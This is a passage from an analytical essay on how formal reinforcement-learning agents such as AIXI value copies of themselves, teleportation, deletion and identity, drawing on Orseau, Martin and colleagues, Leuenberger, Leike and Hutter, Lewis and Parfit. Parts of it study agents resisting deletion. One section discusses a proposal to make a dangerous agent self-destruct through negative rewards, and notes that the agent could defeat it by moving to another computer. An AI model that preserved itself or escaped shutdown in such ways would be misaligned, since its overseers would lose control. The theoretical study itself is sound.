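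AIXI has no concept of slots. It observes only that one action brings R′ and the other brings R, and a very simple environment with a single agent would produce the same percepts. Orseau proves that for any margin ε, however small, there is a history after which AIXI prefers to teleport if R exceeds R′ by more than ε, and prefers to stay if R′ exceeds R by more than ε. (Here rewards lie between 0 and 1.)

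The proof divides the environments that fit AIXI's history into a first group that will agree with the simple environment whatever AIXI does next and a second group that could still depart from it. The second group can distort the comparison by at most its total weight divided by the product of the first group's weight and 1 − γ. A long enough history eliminates so much of the second group that the distortion falls below ε. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the second group must weigh less than a thousandth as much as the first. The theorem guarantees that someone could construct such a history, but not that AIXI would reach one through its own choices.

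### Copying first and deleting afterwards

The second experiment changes only what happens when the agent teleports. The environment now copies it to two slots, its current one and the next. The copy in the next slot receives R. The original, in the current slot, receives 0, and the environment deletes it one step later, whatever action it takes.

The slot-centred agents refuse again if R′ is positive, since teleporting would bring their slot a single reward of 0 and then leave it empty. The copy-centred agent gives each of the two copies a weight of one half. If it teleports at every opportunity, its value V satisfies

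V = ½(R + γV) + ½ · 0

which gives V = R/(2 − γ). If it never teleports, it receives R′ at every step, which is worth R′/(1 − γ) in total. Since the same offer returns each time, Orseau needs to compare only these two policies. The agent teleports if

R > R′ · (2 − γ)/(1 − γ)

R must be more than 11 times R′ when γ is 0.9, and more than 101 times R′ when γ is 0.99. In the first experiment, R only had to be greater than R′.

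The threshold can be written as R′ + R′/(1 − γ), where the second term is the total discounted reward the agent would receive if it stayed forever. The agent demands this much because teleporting halves the weight of its whole future. If no reward can exceed 1 and γ is 0.9, an agent that receives more than about 0.09 per step for staying will refuse every possible offer.

Orseau attributes the large reward the agent requires for teleporting to the brief existence of a copy with a very low value. A few calculations that are not in his paper show how much this requirement depends on how the agent weights that copy. Suppose first that every copy has a weight of one. Then V = R + γV, so teleporting every time is worth R/(1 − γ), and the agent accepts whenever R is greater than R′. The infinite totals that led Orseau to reject such weights do not arise here, because only one copy survives each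 teleportation.

Averaging alone doesn't explain the factor of 11 either. An agent could average over all the agents that exist at each step. If it keeps teleporting, there are always two, one with R and one with 0, so the average is R/2 and the agent accepts if R is more than twice R′. Under Orseau's rule, however, the survivor's weight halves with each teleportation, and the survivor never gets back the weight of the deleted copies.

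| How the agent counts copies | Value of always teleporting | R must exceed (γ = 0.9) | R must exceed (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits its weight equally at each copying (Orseau) | R/(2 − γ) | 11R′ | 101R′ |
| Averages over the agents that exist at each step | R/(2 − 2γ) | 2R′ | 2R′ |
| Gives every copy a weight of one | R/(1 − γ) | R′ | R′ |

Under Orseau's rule, the factor depends heavily on how many short-lived copies the machine produces. With γ at 0.9, each extra one adds 10, so two short-lived copies raise the factor to 21 and three raise it to 31. If there were only one and it also received R before its deletion, the factor would still be 5.5.

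The copy-centred agent's equation also describes a single agent whose teleporter destroys it half the time and otherwise gives it a reward of R. In their 2025 paper on AIXI's utility functions, Wyeth and Hutter calculate a similar case, in which one action doubles the reward but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. They weight the time steps 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which corresponds to a γ of 0.5. Always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3, while always choosing the safe one is worth 1. Orseau's threshold at that γ is 3, so a copy-centred agent would not teleport for a doubled reward either.

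The copy-centred agent therefore behaves as if a coin toss decided whether it survives, although one copy will certainly survive. This makes sense if the agent expects to become one of the two copies but does not know which, as in one of Orseau's interpretations of the formula. It is harder to justify if the weights express equal concern for all copies, because the agent then gives up a tenfold reward just to prevent a copy from existing for one step.

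### Why AIXI never expects to be the deleted copy

In the second experiment, as in the first, AIXI teleports after a suitable history if R is even slightly greater than R′. Each time, the environment gives one copy 0 and deletes it one step later, so any agent that faces the offer again remembers receiving R every time it teleported, even after ten copies have been deleted. Orseau calls this a kind of anthropic effect, since we can only ask the surviving copy what it will do.

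Replacing AIXI's value function with the copy-centred one would not be enough to make AIXI cautious. Orseau expects all his learning agents to behave much like AIXI if they consider every computable environment, because none of their percepts reveal that copies exist. He therefore also studies a narrower set of hypotheses. In all of them the environment copies and deletes agents as in the second experiment, but the agent doesn't know which slots the copies go to. With this set, the copy-centred learner makes exactly the same choices as the copy-centred agent that knows its environment. It knows about the deletions because the designer built them into every hypothesis, and it could not have learned about them by surviving.

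Martin and colleagues propose treating the probability missing from AIXI's predictions as its probability of death, so AIXI can still assign some probability to dying. But they also prove that AIXI's estimate of this probability falls as it survives more danger. They compare a risky environment with a safe one that is identical except that the agent cannot die. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent cannot learn from its own death. Each time it survives a risk, it gives more weight to the hypothesis that its environment is safe.

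Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent initially considers two hypotheses equally likely: that a teleporter kills it half the time, and that the teleporter is harmless. After it survives ten trips, the odds against the first hypothesis are 1,024 to 1, and the agent estimates its chance of dying on the next trip at about 0.05%. If the first hypothesis is true, the chance is still 50%.

Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero along the course of action it actually takes. The estimate can remain high for actions AIXI has never tried. In their example, one action is safe and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never collects evidence that jumping is harmless and may still expect that jumping would kill it.

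Orseau's conclusion seems to apply to an AIXI that has already teleported many times. One that has never teleported might refuse in case teleporting kills it, and so never learn what happens. If someone forced it through the machine often enough, the surviving copy would eventually go in willingly.

Deletion counts as 0 in Orseau's formulas, just as death does in Martin and colleagues' account, so making all rewards negative can reverse his agents' choices too. Suppose R and R′ are both 0.5, and a designer subtracts 1 from every reward. For a slot-centred agent in the first experiment, each step in its slot is now worth −0.5 and leaving is worth 0, so it leaves at once. For a copy-centred agent in the second experiment with γ at 0.9, staying forever used to be worth 5 and teleporting every time 0.45. Now they are worth −5 and −1.36, so this agent changes its mind as well. (These figures are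 not from either paper.)

The reversal bears on a tentative proposal by Martin and colleagues to give an agent negative rewards so that it destroys itself once it becomes capable enough to be dangerous. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would pose risks of its own. Copying adds another risk, because a slot-centred agent could achieve its aim by moving to a different computer, which would empty its original slot but leave the program running.

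### An agent that keeps to its habits

A static slot-centred agent that knows its environment never agrees to teleport, but one that has to learn its environment may teleport out of habit. Orseau gives this learner the narrower set of hypotheses, in which the slots are unknown. Under some of these hypotheses, teleporting takes the rewarded copy to a different slot. Under others, the rewarded copy remains in the old slot, and declining to teleport moves the agent. The percepts are the same under all of them.

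Suppose R and R′ are equal, and someone forces the agent to follow one fixed policy from the first step, such as always teleporting or always staying. Orseau proves that if this goes on for long enough, the agent will continue the policy by choice.

A simplified version with only three hypotheses, which is not in the paper, shows why. The agent cares about slot 1.

| Hypothesis | Weight |
|---|---|
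| Neither action takes the agent out of its slot | 0.5 |
| Only teleporting takes it out | 0.3 |
| Only staying takes it out | 0.2 |

After one forced teleportation, the second hypothesis no longer affects the agent's choice, because if it is true, the agent has already left slot 1 and nothing it does can matter. Teleporting again would keep the agent in slot 1 under the first and third hypotheses, which have a combined weight of 0.7. Staying would keep it there only under the first, which has a weight of 0.5, so the agent teleports. If someone had forced it to stay instead, the third hypothesis would no longer have affected its choice, and the agent would have chosen to stay, with a weight of 0.8 for staying and 0.5 for teleporting.

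Orseau's full set of hypotheses requires a longer period of training. In some of them, the agent stays in slot 1 for a while under the forced policy and then moves. As the policy continues, more of these are ruled out, and the combined weight of the rest shrinks towards zero. In another hypothesis, the agent stays in slot 1 as long as it follows the policy and moves to slot 2 as soon as it does anything else. The weight of this hypothesis doesn't shrink. Once it exceeds the combined weight of the hypotheses in which the agent moves later, departing from the policy is worth less to the agent than following it.

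Orseau writes that the agent "believes (or hopes)" it has always been in the slot that defines its identity. "Hopes" seems the better word, because the percepts would be the same under every hypothesis and so give the agent no reason to think it is still in slot 1. It ignores the possibility that it has left because it has nothing to gain in that case. In the real environment of the second experiment, an agent forced to teleport leaves slot 1 on the first trip, and from then on it tries to protect a connection with slot 1 that no longer exists.

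The theorem covers only equal rewards, and a large enough difference might make an agent change its habit. In the simplified version, an agent in the habit of teleporting would stop if R′ were more than 1.4 times R, since 0.7/0.5 is 1.4.

### The red room and the blue room

In his conference talk on the two papers, Orseau asks the audience whether they would accept the following offer. You go to sleep in a grey room. During the night, an automatic process duplicates you and moves the left copy to a blue room and the right copy to a red room. In the morning, the copy in the blue room receives $100,000 and the copy in the red room dies painlessly.

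He then asks whether you would accept if someone had already made you do this on 1,000 nights without payment, and you had woken up in the blue room every time. He adds that on the next night the left copy will go to the red room and the right copy to the blue one.

The slides don't include answers, but the formal agents suggest some. A copy-centred agent gives each room a weight of one half. If the rest of its life is worth L dollars to it, it accepts when ½(100,000 + L) > L, so L must be below $100,000. Its answer is the same after 1,000 nights, and the exchange of rooms makes no difference to it. If it gave every copy a weight of one, it would accept no matter how much it valued its life.

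People who have been through 1,000 nights might find it harder to ignore their experience. They have always been the left copy and always woken up in the blue room. After the exchange, those who conclude that they are the one who wakes up in the blue room would accept again, while those who conclude that they are the left copy would refuse, much as Orseau's learner is afraid to depart from its routine. Nothing they remember favours one conclusion over the other. Their 1,000 safe mornings are also not evidence that the process is safe, because another copy died each time.

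### What the choices imply about identity

In his talk, Orseau proposes studying identity by experiment. The experimenter offers a rational agent a reward for an action that has certain other consequences. If the agent refuses, something in those consequences fails to preserve its identity, because the agent that would receive the reward is not the one that has to act. By this test, a slot-centred agent does not survive teleportation. Orseau calls this agent a "locationist" and the copy-centred agent a "contentist", because the copy-centred agent's identity depends on the information in its memory.

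A copy-centred agent's refusal to teleport can be hard to interpret. If γ is 0.9 and staying gives a reward of 1, the agent teleports for a reward of 2 in the first experiment, but refuses 2 and accepts 12 in the second. The surviving copy has the same program and memories of its life before the trip in all three cases, so it would be strange if its identity depended on the size of the reward. An acceptance can be just as hard to interpret, since AIXI accepts without any idea that copies exist, and the habituated learner accepts because of what someone once forced it to do.

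Orseau concludes that identity is about what an agent predicts its future will be. Each value function assumes an answer to what the agent's future will be, and Orseau uses his theorems to derive how an agent with that answer behaves. The theorems cannot be used to prove the answer correct, because the designer chose it in writing the value function. When the copy-centred and slot-centred agents both know the environment, they agree about which slots will be occupied and what reward each will receive, so neither accepts or refuses teleportation because of a factual mistake.

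A designer may still reject a formula because of its consequences. Demanding 11 times the reward to avoid a copy that exists for one step seems excessive, and so does keeping to a routine for the sake of a slot the agent left long ago. But these judgements depend on the designer's own view of what should matter to an agent. In the slot paper, Orseau accepts that it is unclear whether his agents behave correctly in all situations, and that the problem is defining "correctly". Leuenberger, who also proposes a test for teleportation, tries to derive the weight of each copy from description length instead of leaving it to the designer.

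## Weighting other patterns by how simply they can be described

In a theory he drafted in 2014 and revised in 2017, Leuenberger proposes that the weight an agent should give another mind depends on how many bits it takes to describe that mind, given a full description of the agent. He derives this from space-time embedding and from Hutter's argument about what a theory of everything must contain.

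### Why a theory of everything needs an address

*A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2009) describes a theory that is perfectly accurate but useless. A very short program writes out the whole numbers in binary, one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). The resulting string contains every finite pattern of bits, so if the universe is finite, a complete recording of it appears somewhere in the string. But the program can't be used to predict anything until someone specifies where in the string our universe is, and that takes as many bits as the recording itself.

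Hutter therefore requires a complete theory to have two parts. One program, q, generates a universe, and another, s, finds the observer in that universe and extracts what the observer sees. Among the pairs that reproduce all of the observer's past observations, he selects the one with the smallest total length:

Length(q) + Length(s)

Hutter calls the second part observer localisation. In an ordinary universe it adds little to the length of the description. He estimates that 75 bits are enough to pick out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, 3 more to pick out the Earth and 33 more to pick out one of 7 billion people, for a total of 111 bits. He guesses that a straightforward program for known physics would take about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and that the shortest might be a tenth as long.

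He also gives a reason why each extra bit should halve a theory's probability. Suppose every program of up to L bits is equally likely to be the one that generates our universe. Adding unused bits to the end of a program does not change what it does, so a program of l bits has about 2^(L−l) longer versions, and a program one bit shorter has twice as many.

Hutter uses these lengths to predict what a single observer will see next. Counting bits this way would also have settled, somewhat arbitrarily, which computer's Tuesday belonged to the copied office program. Leuenberger accepts such weights and uses them to measure value as well as probability.

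### From policies to mind-states

Hutter represents an observer's experience by a stream of data, such as the signals from the sensory nerves. Leuenberger objects that damage to the visual cortex changes what a person experiences even if the eyes send the same signals. He therefore represents experience by the state of the whole brain, which he calls a *mind-state*. He also interprets Orseau and Ring's πₜ as a mind-state.

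He then fills in the parts of the value formula that Orseau and Ring left open:

1. Every sequence of mind-states gets a prior probability, which is the chance that a universal computer running a random program would output it. As in AIXI, a program of length l contributes 2^(−l).
2. The agent's present mind-state, a, is the only evidence. Leuenberger argues that it contains everything the agent currently knows.
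3. The unknown position of a in the sequence gets a prior too. Position n has a probability of about 2^(−K(n)), which favours positions with short descriptions.
4. The horizon function gives the utility at position n a weight of about 2^(−K(n)) too.

The value of being in mind-state a is then a sum over all mind-states b:

V(a) = Σ w(b|a) · u(b)

The weight w(b|a) is the expected total of the horizon weights at the positions where b occurs. Leuenberger's main result is that w(b|a) is of the order of

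2^(−K(b|a))

where K(b|a) is the length of the shortest program that outputs b when its input is a. "Of the order" means that the ratio of the two quantities stays between two positive constants. Nobody knows what those constants are.

The derivation has two weak points, neither of which the paper discusses. When Leuenberger conditions on a, he averages over its possible positions using their prior probabilities, although a is more likely to be found at some positions than at others. This does no harm, because a later line uses the correct denominator. The second problem is not corrected. By a standard theorem about description length, the number of extra bits needed to describe b along with a is the number needed to describe b given both a and the number K(a). A program that receives only a may need more bits to make up for not having K(a). If a has a description of 160,000 bits, the difference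 could be 17 bits or more, so the terms Leuenberger treats as constants may vary.

The weight w(b|a) does not refer to time, and the sequence need not list mind-states in the order they happened, so yesterday's mind-state may weigh as much as tomorrow's. This makes little difference to an agent's choices because, as Leuenberger notes, actions can mostly affect only the future. The weight does not refer to persons either, so b may belong to someone else.

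### A successor at 20 bits and another at 30

Suppose that, given the office program's state on Monday, its successor on the old computer takes 20 bits to describe and its successor on the new computer takes 30. The successor on the old computer then has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the one on the new computer, up to a constant factor.

*Keep* gives a reward of 1 to the old computer and 0 to the new one, while *share* gives 0.6 to each. If these rewards are the utilities of the two mind-states and the old computer's successor has a weight of 1, *keep* is worth 1 and *share* about 0.6006. If the two descriptions were equally long, *share* would be worth 1.2 and *keep* still 1.

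*Keep* is better only if the old computer's successor has more than 1.5 times the weight of the other, a difference of about 0.6 bits. The unknown constants can easily exceed that. If each weight could be wrong by a factor of 40 in either direction, a little over five bits, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 to about 1.6 million, and the theorem would not settle which action is better.

Leuenberger's weights avoid the infinite totals that led Orseau to average over copies. The horizon weights add up to at most 1, so the total weight of all mind-states cannot exceed 1, however many copies there are. A million different copies cannot all have very short descriptions, since most of them need about 20 bits just to distinguish them from the others.

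But the formula can divide this total very unevenly. In Orseau's doubling environment, each of the 2^1000 agents that exist after 1,000 steps remembers a different sequence of percepts. Most of these sequences take about 1,000 bits to describe. The sequence of all 0s may take only a few dozen, so the agent that received it would outweigh a typical copy by a factor of more than 2^900. A copy-centred agent would weight them all equally. It is hard to see why a copy should matter more because its percepts are easier to describe.

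### Teleporters, strangers and simulated brains

Leuenberger's test for teleportation compares two expected weights. The first is the weight that a traveller, the day before the trip, gives to the mind-state that will exist the day after it. The second is the weight they would give to their mind-state two days ahead if they stayed at home. Teleportation can be an acceptable way to travel if the first divided by the second is close to 1, but is in this sense equivalent to suicide if the ratio is close to 0. Leuenberger also intends the test for brain uploading that destroys the original brain, and for programs that move between computers over the internet.

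He does not mention that K(b|a) depends only on what a and b contain, not on how b came about. If the replica's mind-state is exactly the one the traveller would have had at home, the ratio is 1, whatever the machine did to the body. If the two states differ, the ratio also depends on what the traveller experienced. If a day on Mars takes ten more bits to describe than a day at home, the ratio is 1/1,024. An equally eventful train trip would give the same ratio, and nobody would conclude from it that the trip killed the traveller.

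A second application is to the question of whether it is more rational to pursue one's own good or everyone's, which the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the "profoundest problem of ethics". Leuenberger defines a number, Λ, that compares the average weight an agent gives to other people's future mind-states with the average weight it gives to its own. He considers egoism more rational if Λ is very close to 0, and utilitarianism more rational if it is close to 1. He leaves calculating Λ to future research.

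Hutter's figures allow a rough estimate, which is not in either paper. If describing a stranger's future mind-state takes 33 bits more than describing one's own, each stranger has about one 8.6-billionth of one's own weight, and Leuenberger's criterion favours egoism. But 7 billion strangers would together have about 0.8 times one's own weight, so an egoist would be ignoring almost half of the total. A very small Λ therefore does not show that egoism maximises V, because Λ is an average and V is a sum.

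The estimate also assumes that all strangers are equally hard to describe. Some are easier to describe than most, such as the world's oldest person or someone in the same room, so their wellbeing would count for more.

Leuenberger's third application is to minds on different kinds of hardware. Given the complete history of the universe, it may take more bits to extract a mind-state from a computer than from a brain. He summarises this with a "substrate dependent factor" for each kind of hardware, which is the average probability that a random program with access to that history would output one of the mind-states on that hardware.

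He uses this factor to revise Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, according to which we are probably simulated if simulated people vastly outnumber real ones. Leuenberger multiplies the number of people in each group by the group's factor. With 1,000 simulated people for every real one, a simple head count gives a 99.9% chance of being simulated. If each simulated mind takes 20 more bits to extract, the chance falls to about 0.1%. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

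*The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness* (Leuenberger, 2021) applies the idea to a copied person. A scientist scans a philosopher's brain and runs a simulation of him in an identical room. The two talk by video and conclude that neither can tell which of them is the original. Each room has a red door and a blue door. The original gets a large sum of money if he leaves by the red door and nothing if he leaves by the blue one. The simulated philosopher is tortured to death if he takes the red door and dies painlessly if he takes the blue one.

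Leuenberger argues that the philosopher should take the red door. A program that extracts his experience from a brain can work almost directly from the movement of electric charges. A program that extracts the same experience from a computer also has to interpret the layers of software that represent his neurons. If this takes δ more bits, the odds that he is the original are 2^δ to 1. Twenty bits would make the odds about a million to one, and software is usually far more complex than that.

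The size of the software may be the wrong measure, however, because the extracting program might be able to look up the software instead of containing it. The program has access to the entire history of the universe, which includes the simulator's source code. Going by Hutter's estimates, the code's address might take only a hundred bits or so. A simulator also stores each neuron's voltage as a number, which could be easier to extract than a voltage in living tissue. It is therefore unclear how large δ is, or even whether it favours the brain.

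The simulated philosopher would follow the same argument through the red door and be tortured. Leuenberger can accept this because he interprets a low weight as a low quantity of consciousness. His earlier paper suggests that engineers could design hardware with a factor so low that people could exploit the minds running on it. He thinks synthetic minds should have appropriate rights until someone has built such hardware and calculated its factor.

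### One exact copy or two

On Tuesday morning, before any new percept arrives, the programs on the two office computers are in exactly the same state. They correspond to a single mind-state b, so they share one term in the sum for V(a). The second copy can affect V(a) only if it increases w(b|a).

Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* describes a closely related theory, which weights moments of experience by the probability that a random program would output them. UDASSA stands for "universal distribution" and "absolute self selection assumption". Finney imagines infinitely many computers running all possible programs and defines a pattern's weight as the fraction of them that output it. He concludes that exact copies count, so a pattern with more copies has more weight.

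How much weight a second copy adds depends on how programs locate it. Hutter describes two ways to locate an observer, though he does not discuss exact copies. A program can specify the observer's coordinates in space and time. A second copy then has its own coordinates, which take about as many bits to specify, so the total weight doubles. A program can also list observers and specify a number on the list. If the list contains only one copy, no number is needed. If it contains two, each takes one more bit to specify and has half the weight, so the total stays the same.

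A second exact copy therefore changes the weight by at most one bit. Since Leuenberger's result holds only up to unknown constants, it cannot distinguish one exact copy from two. It might not even distinguish one from a million, because a million copies add at most 20 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't help the designer decide whether a second heart is worth anything if the two hearts belong to agents in identical states.

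*Law without law* (2017), which also tries to base predictions on observers' states, asks a similar question: if a person is scanned and then simulated in several virtual worlds, will they wake up in a simulation and, if so, in which one? It argues that the physical details of the body and the computer alone do not seem to be an appropriate basis for an answer. In Leuenberger's theory, those details still matter, because they affect how many bits it takes to find the person.

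### The choice of reference machine

The unknown constants arise because description length depends on the reference machine, the computer that runs the descriptions. A pattern's shortest program may be longer on one universal computer than on another, but the difference never exceeds a limit that is the same for all patterns, because each computer can run a program that imitates the other.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the choice of reference machine is relatively harmless for prediction but can be disastrous for action. If a learner uses description length to predict a computable sequence of bits, changing the reference machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. No such guarantee exists for AIXI.

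In their main example, they choose any computable policy and construct a reference machine on which AIXI follows it. On this machine, AIXI assigns high probability to a world that behaves normally while AIXI follows the policy but gives it a reward of 0 forever after any deviation. As long as AIXI follows the policy, it gets no evidence against this belief, because such a world produces exactly the same percepts as a normal one. AIXI will deviate only if it expects the policy to bring almost no future reward.

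The machine can be similar to an ordinary one. Suppose AIXI is to obey whenever it expects a value above 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new machine then needs only 10 extra bits to run any program written for the original machine. By the same method, Leike and Hutter show that some reference machine makes doing nothing almost the most intelligent policy on Legg and Hutter's measure, and that another gives AIXI a score close to 0. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

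Leuenberger's weights are just as easy to manipulate, although Leike and Hutter do not consider them. In the earlier example, one successor had a 20-bit description and the other a 30-bit description. Consider a new machine that runs the 30-bit program when given the single bit 1, and runs any program for the old machine when given a 0 followed by that program. The new machine is universal, but the two descriptions now take 21 bits and 1 bit. The second successor's weight therefore goes from about a thousandth of the first's to about a million times the first's.

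One could reply that the abbreviation is artificial. Leike and Hutter also call their own reference machines unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. They describe how Markus Müller tried to rank universal computers by how easily they simulate one another, looking for a stable probability distribution over the computers, and found that none exists. One could also require that a new machine and some standard machine be able to simulate each other with short programs, but someone would still have to choose the standard.

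Leuenberger acknowledges the unknown constants and suggests that researchers agree on one mechanism for generating mind-states, preferably one suited to networks, since he sees both space-time and minds as networks. An agreement would make the weights definite but would not show that they are right, any more than an agreement to use Orseau's equal weights would.

A bad choice of reference machine is a worse problem here than in ordinary prediction because no later evidence can correct it. Leuenberger argues that no experiment could decide between theories of identity. He would therefore combine all computable theories, giving simpler ones more weight, and he suggests that this mixture may be the ultimate theory of the subject because nothing could improve on it. But if so, nothing could reveal that the mixture was based on a bad reference machine either. Similarly, an AIXI agent that never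 deviates from its policy because it expects to do much worse can't discover that its reference machine was a bad choice.

### One utility function for every mind

Even with definite weights, calculating V would also require the utility of each mind-state. Leuenberger uses a single utility function for all minds, pleasure minus suffering, whereas Orseau and Ring leave the choice open.

He considers the objection that an agent could reverse the function for everyone but itself and so count other people's suffering as good. He answers with the same appeal to simplicity that would count against *original heart*.

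This defence fails even if Occam's razor applies to utility functions. A function that gives every mind-state a utility of 0 is simpler than one that has to detect pleasure and suffering, so a consistent preference for simplicity would leave agents with nothing to aim for. Leuenberger avoids this result by assuming from the start that utility represents pleasure and suffering, which may be a reasonable ethical assumption but does not follow from description length.

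An agent can also be selfish without a long description of itself. The rule "reverse the sign for any mind that takes more than 25 bits to describe from here" identifies no one in particular, and every agent could use it. Leuenberger's formula cannot express this rule through u(b), because u takes only the other mind-state as input, not the agent's own. The formula therefore excludes the rule because of the form he gives the utility function, not because the rule is complex.

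In a mailing-list exchange in January 2017, Potapov, who had co-written a 2014 paper on "universal empathy" in AI, called Leuenberger's concept of ethics quite controversial. They also disagreed about an example in Leuenberger's paper, in which a machine can make an agent believe that everyone else feels wonderful while making them miserable. Leuenberger claims that an agent motivated only by compassion would use the machine, but one that maximises V would not, and that this makes the second agent morally superior.

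Potapov replied that the agent in his own paper might refuse too, because it tries to work out the true state of the world and learns to value that. If it knew that the machine would deceive it, it would see no value in the result. He seems to be right. As with the delusion box, the decision depends on whether the utility function is defined over other people's actual states or over the agent's impressions of them. A designer can define it over the actual states without weighting anyone by description length.

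## Whether a value over histories can express "mine"

Unlike Leuenberger's utility function, Orseau and Ring's can depend on every fact about who received what, but it still cannot represent the preferences of two selfish copies at once. The argument for this, which Orseau and Ring do not discuss, applies an old point from philosophy to their formula.

### Two copies that disagree about two histories

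A technician copies a program, and the copies run on computers A and B. In history h, the copy on A receives a reward of 1 and the copy on B receives 0. In history h′, the rewards are swapped and everything else is the same.

1. A selfish copy on A prefers h to h′, and a selfish copy on B prefers h′ to h.
2. A utility function over histories gives one number to h and one number to h′.
3. It therefore ranks h higher, ranks h′ higher or ranks them equally.
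4. None of these rankings matches the preferences of both copies.

The utility function needs a second input, the copy's place. A more detailed history would not help, because the copies already agree about everything that happens in h and h′. Let v(h, i) be the value of history h to the copy in place i. Then v(h, A) = v(h′, B) = 1 and v(h, B) = v(h′, A) = 0, so v represents both copies' preferences correctly.

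However, V averages over histories and has no term for a place, so a designer who starts from v has to remove the place again. One way is to give A a weight of w and B a weight of 1 − w:

u(h) = w · v(h, A) + (1 − w) · v(h, B)

This gives h a utility of w and h′ a utility of 1 − w. If w is above one half, the function matches A's preference, and if w is below one half, it matches B's. At exactly one half, it gives both histories the same utility, although neither copy is indifferent between them.

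The designer could write one utility function for A and another for B. But the designer chooses only one initial program, and the two functions may favour different programs. Armstrong explains why identical agents can want different things. Two nationalists may both believe in "my country right or wrong" and be on opposite sides because they live in different places. If each replaced "my country" with the country's name, their beliefs would no longer be identical.

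V can still score an initial program whose copies behave selfishly, but it cannot treat A's reward as all that matters and B's reward as all that matters in the same calculation.

### Wanting to be one of the winners

In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis also uses the example to make a point about desire. Suppose both gods want the world to be exactly as it is, but do not care which god they are. If one of them began to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new desire without wanting the world to be any different.

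Another of Lewis's examples is even closer to the case of A and B. Two amnesiacs are lost, one in a library at Stanford and the other in the Widener library. The first has to go downstairs to get out, and the second has to go up. Each has read about both of them and does not know which he is. If both go down, only the first escapes, so a single world contains a good outcome and a bad one. Lewis writes that a lost man wants to inhabit such a world "as one of its winners".

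To represent this desire, Lewis uses W. V. Quine's idea of a centred world, which is a world with a marked place or inhabitant. Quine's example is a cat that wants to escape from a dog by getting onto a roof. If a world contains one such cat on a roof and another in the dog's jaws, it is both what the cat wants and what it fears. Marking one of the cats settles which it is. Lewis says that decision theory hardly has to change, because probabilities and utilities can apply to centred worlds instead of worlds. The function v is a utility function over centred worlds.

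Adding a label to each history that identifies the original program's true continuation does not remove the need for the second input. If the label is attached to the copy on A, a utility function that rewards the labelled copy ranks h above h′, but a selfish copy on B still prefers h′. Lewis considers a similar proposal about knowledge, that two worlds can be exactly alike except that the gods have traded places. He replies that even a god who knew which of these worlds was his would not know which mountain he was on.

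A fuller description of the agent would not express "mine" either. *Primitive Self-Ascription* (2015) emphasises that, for Lewis, attributing a property to oneself is a basic relation, distinct from attributing it to someone who fits a description and happens to be oneself.

Centred worlds have a disadvantage, though. Daniel Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, objects that Lewis's account misrepresents the many desires that rank outcomes in which the person who has the desire does not exist. For instance, a program might want a heart in the Game of Life to survive after the program is deleted. That history has no place from which v could evaluate the outcome, whereas an ordinary utility function over histories depends only on whether the heart is there.

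### What a designer could put in place of "mine"

A designer can keep Orseau and Ring's formula by replacing "my reward" with something that a history does contain. The table compares four replacements, using invented cases in which only the final rewards count. In the merger, the two copies combine into one program on computer C, which receives a reward of 1. In the lookalike case, the program receives 0 on A, and a stranger who has never heard of it writes an identical program, which receives 1 on B.

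| What the utility function returns | h | h′ | Merger | Lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward on computer A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The average over the program's descendants | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| The sum over all programs of the same kind, divided by two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The average over all programs of the same kind | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the value is defined by a location, such as computer A, both copies work for whatever program is there, like Orseau's static slot-centred agent. A merged program counts only if it ends up on A, and an unrelated lookalike counts in full if someone installs it there.

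A commenter on Wei Dai's essay *Where do selfish values come from?* suggests that an agent can refer to itself without naming anything. A file offset in a computer's memory (a number that gives a position in a file) refers to particular data only because it is on that computer. It still refers to the same data if someone moves the whole computer, but it refers to something else if someone copies the number to a computer with different files. "My register" works the same way inside a program, but the designer's utility function is not on either computer, so that phrase does not pick out a register for it.

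### Following a line of descent

In *Personal Identity* (1971), Derek Parfit discusses an operation in which surgeons divide a man's brain and transplant each half into a new body. Both resulting people have his character and seem to remember his life. Most people would agree that he would survive if only one half were transplanted successfully, so it is hard to see why he would die if both were. Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" But nothing makes the man one of the resulting people rather than the other, and he cannot be identical to both, since they are different people.

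Parfit concludes that the man's relation to each of them contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, even though it is not identity. Parfit (1993) later argued that identity is not what matters in survival, because identity must be one-to-one and what matters need not be.

This supports a utility function that counts both descendants, but it does not determine how much each should count. Parfit compares dividing to taking a drug that doubles a person's remaining years, except that the extra years run at the same time. That comparison seems to favour adding the descendants' rewards over averaging them, which is the method used in the table and by Orseau's copy-centred agent.

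A designer who insists on identity could use another of Parfit's definitions, under which a later person is the same as an earlier one only if no one else alive at that later time is also mentally continuous with the earlier one. A utility function based on this definition would assign 0 to both h and h′, because the original program has no unique successor. The best initial program would then try hard to avoid being duplicated. Parfit considers it absurd to treat division as death.

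According to Parfit's reply to Lewis, Lewis tried to save identity by saying that the operation involves two people all along, who share their early stages. If the same were true of the copied program, two programs would already have been running on Monday as a single block of bits. Each would have a definite future, so "my reward" would no longer be ambiguous for either. But the designer can choose only the bits they share, and those bits belong equally to the program that ends up on A and the one that ends up on B.

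Mergers raise a different problem. When two people fuse in Parfit's thought experiments, the resulting person keeps both sets of memories and any compatible desires. Opposite desires of equal strength cancel out, so a Labour voter and a Conservative fuse into a floating voter. By the same reasoning, a copy that wants only h and a copy that wants only h′ would merge into a program that is indifferent between h and h′.

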